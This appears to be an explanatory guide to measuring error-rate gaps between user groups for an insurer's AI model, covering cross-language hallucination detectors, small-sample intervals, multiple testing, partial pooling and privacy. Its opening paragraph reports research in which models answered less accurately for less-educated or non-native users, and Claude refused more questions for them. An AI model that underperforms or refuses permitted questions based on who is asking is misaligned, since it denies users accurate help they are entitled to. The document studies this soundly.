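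Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put a short biography of the user before each multiple-choice question. GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B were all less accurate on questions about common misconceptions when the biography described someone with little education or a non-native English speaker. Claude refused almost 11% of questions when the biography combined these traits, compared with 3.6% without a biography. For highly educated users, country of origin made almost no difference to GPT-4 and Llama 3, but Claude did worse for users from Iran. The models are now old, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the biographies were caricatures.

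The insurer can use the same approach without collecting personal data. It can ask the assistant its fixed set of 400 questions twice, once as written and once with typing errors added, and compare the results with McNemar's test. Because the underlying questions are the same, a difference can't come from one group asking harder ones.

Translating the questions into Polish would test the language in a similar way, but the translations need checking. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini translate short factual questions for *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* and found faults in about one in ten of the translations they checked. Faulty translations could make the assistant look worse in Polish than it is. Translated questions also leave out anything that only Polish speakers ask, so the set should include some real Polish questions.

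### Gaps created by the detector

A detector can create a gap between two groups whose true error rates are equal. Suppose 4% of answers are unsupported in both English and Polish, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 in both. Its specificity is 0.95 in English but 0.88 in Polish. The flag rates are

English: 0.80 × 0.04 + 0.05 × 0.96 = 8.0%

Polish: 0.80 × 0.04 + 0.12 × 0.96 = 14.7%.

Correcting the Polish flag rate with the English sensitivity and specificity gives an error rate of 13%, which widens the gap. The Polish rate at the start of this section was also 13%, so an insurer that calibrated its judge only in English could report that figure when the true rate was 4%.

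The detector can also hide a real gap. If 8% of Polish answers were unsupported and the detector caught only 40% of them, with a specificity of 0.95, the Polish flag rate would be 7.8%. That is slightly below the English flag rate, although the true error rate is twice as high in Polish as in English.

Datta and colleagues tested detectors in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, using questions without retrieval. On questions about capitals, the models' accuracy was on average 66% lower in Urdu than in English, while the AUROC of a detector that uses internal signals was only 11% lower. The 11% figure somewhat understates the detector's decline, because guessing already gives an AUROC of 50%. The detector's AUROC fell from 79% to about 70%, so it lost roughly 30% of its advantage over guessing.

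Each of those detectors was trained and tested in the same language. A similar detector trained only on English had an average AUROC on the capitals questions of 80% in English but about 52% in Urdu, which is close to guessing. Training on all five languages together raised the Urdu average to 67%, compared with 70% for a detector trained on Urdu alone. Even a good AUROC in both languages would not show that the same flagging threshold suits both.

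Other detectors also do worse in languages that their models handle less well. *MultiHaluDet* (2026), which uses hidden states, scored about 98% in English and 96% in French on HaluEval's artificial errors, but did worst in Amharic. *Multilingual Self-Taught Faithfulness Evaluators* (Alfano, Al Marjani and colleagues, 2025) found that the performance of faithfulness judges in a language consistently tracked the model's general ability in that language.

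Amiraz and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used as a judge, agreed with native speakers on over 95% of answers in both English and Arabic. However, it compared each answer with a known correct answer, which is easier than checking an answer against several passages.

Polish speakers should therefore label a separate calibration set. Even then, the corrected rate may be too imprecise for a small group. If the set contained 400 supported Polish answers, uncertainty about the judge's specificity alone would give a margin of 4.5 points. Having people label 500 random answers, without using the judge, would give a margin of 1.7 points.

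### Small groups

Suppose annotators check 50 Polish answers and find six unsupported. The measured rate is 12%, but the true rate could be half or twice that. With a measured rate p, n answers and z = 1.96, the Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n).

For six errors in 50 answers, the Wilson interval runs from about 6% to 24%. The simpler margin of error used for larger samples gives 3% to 21%. With no errors in 50 answers, that margin shrinks to zero, while the Wilson interval still reaches 7%.

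A random sample of all answers contains few from a small group, so the insurer should oversample Polish answers. The table compares two ways to allocate 1,000 human labels, using the error rates of 3% and 13%.

| Labels | Margin for Polish | Margin for the overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| 900 English, 100 Polish | ±6.6 points | ±1.2 points |
| 500 English, 500 Polish | ±2.9 points | ±1.4 points |

The equal split more than halves the margin of error for Polish. It barely affects the overall margin, provided the insurer weights each language by its real share of questions. Without the weights, the overall error rate would be 8% instead of 4%.

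### Testing many groups

The more groups an operator tests, the more likely it is that one will look bad by chance. If the insurer compares 20 groups with the average at the 5% level, and none of them really differs, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%,

assuming the tests are independent. Small samples can make such a false alarm look serious. If all 20 groups had a true error rate of 4%, and annotators checked 50 answers from each, there would be about a one in four chance that at least one group had six or more errors.

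The simplest protection is for the insurer to write down, before it sees any results, a few groups where it expects problems or where errors would do the most harm. With five groups instead of 20, the chance of a false alarm falls to 23%. The insurer can still explore other groups afterwards, but it should confirm any gap on new answers before reporting it.

The insurer can also use a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so each of the 20 groups would need a p-value below 0.0025. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at about 5% but misses more real gaps. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict. The insurer sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares them in order with 0.0025, 0.0050, 0.0075 and so on, and reports every group up to the last one below its threshold. If the three smallest p-values were 0.001, 0.004 and 0.03, and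 none of the others passed, it would report two groups, compared with one under Bonferroni. The method is designed to keep the expected share of false alarms among the reported groups below 5%, which suits an insurer that will investigate each one anyway.

### Partial pooling

Treating every small group separately gives erratic rates, while using the overall rate for all of them hides real differences. Partial pooling is a compromise that moves each group's rate toward the average:

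estimate = (errors + k × overall rate) ÷ (answers + k).

The number k works like a set of extra answers of average quality. It should be small if groups really differ a lot and large if they don't. If m is the overall rate and s is the typical difference between a group's true rate and m, a common choice is

k = m(1 − m) ÷ s² − 1.

If the overall rate is 4% and groups typically differ from it by two percentage points, k is 95. A group with six errors in 50 answers then has an estimated rate of (6 + 3.8) ÷ 145, or 6.8%, instead of its raw 12%. A group with 60 errors in 500 answers has the same raw rate, but its estimate is 10.7% because the larger sample gets more weight.

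Partial pooling makes a ranking of groups less misleading, because the smallest groups no longer fill the top and bottom places by chance. But it can make a small group with a serious problem look almost average, so the insurer should publish the raw counts next to the pooled estimates. If it has enough other languages with few translated pages, it should pool Polish with those. It also needs a reasonable number of groups to estimate s, and two languages are too few.

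### Choosing groups and protecting privacy

The most useful groups are those where the operator could fix a problem. If the insurer finds a high error rate for Polish questions about refunds, it can translate the refund page. A high error rate for customers aged 45 to 54 has no obvious fix, although it could reflect a topic they ask about more often. Language, topic, type of policy and whether the search found anything are good starting points, and the insurer can get them from its logs without asking customers about themselves.

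Other attributes are often missing. If the insurer asks customers whether they have a disability that affects how they use the website, many will skip the question, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. The insurer should report "not stated" as a separate group instead of dropping these customers or assuming the answer is no.

Software can guess missing user attributes, but its mistakes usually make the gap between groups look smaller. Suppose it guesses from customers' writing whether they are native English speakers, and the true error rates are 13% for non-native speakers and 3% for everyone else. If 70% of the customers it labels as non-native really are, along with 5% of those it labels as native, the measured rates will be 10.0% and 3.5%, a gap of 6.5 points instead of 10.

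The guess can also exaggerate the gap. If the software relies on typing errors, and those errors also cause failed searches, it will tend to put customers who got bad answers in the non-native group, including native speakers who type carelessly. The insurer would then do better to group the questions by typing errors, which it can observe directly and try to fix with spelling correction.

Guessing ethnic origin from a name is unreliable and intrusive, and European data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnic origin and health. A safer option is to recruit a panel of customers who agree to share these details for testing. The insurer can store the details separately from the conversations and avoid publishing error rates for groups so small that readers could identify someone. Panel members may write more carefully than ordinary customers, so the insurer should compare the panel's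 error rate with the rate in live traffic before relying on it.
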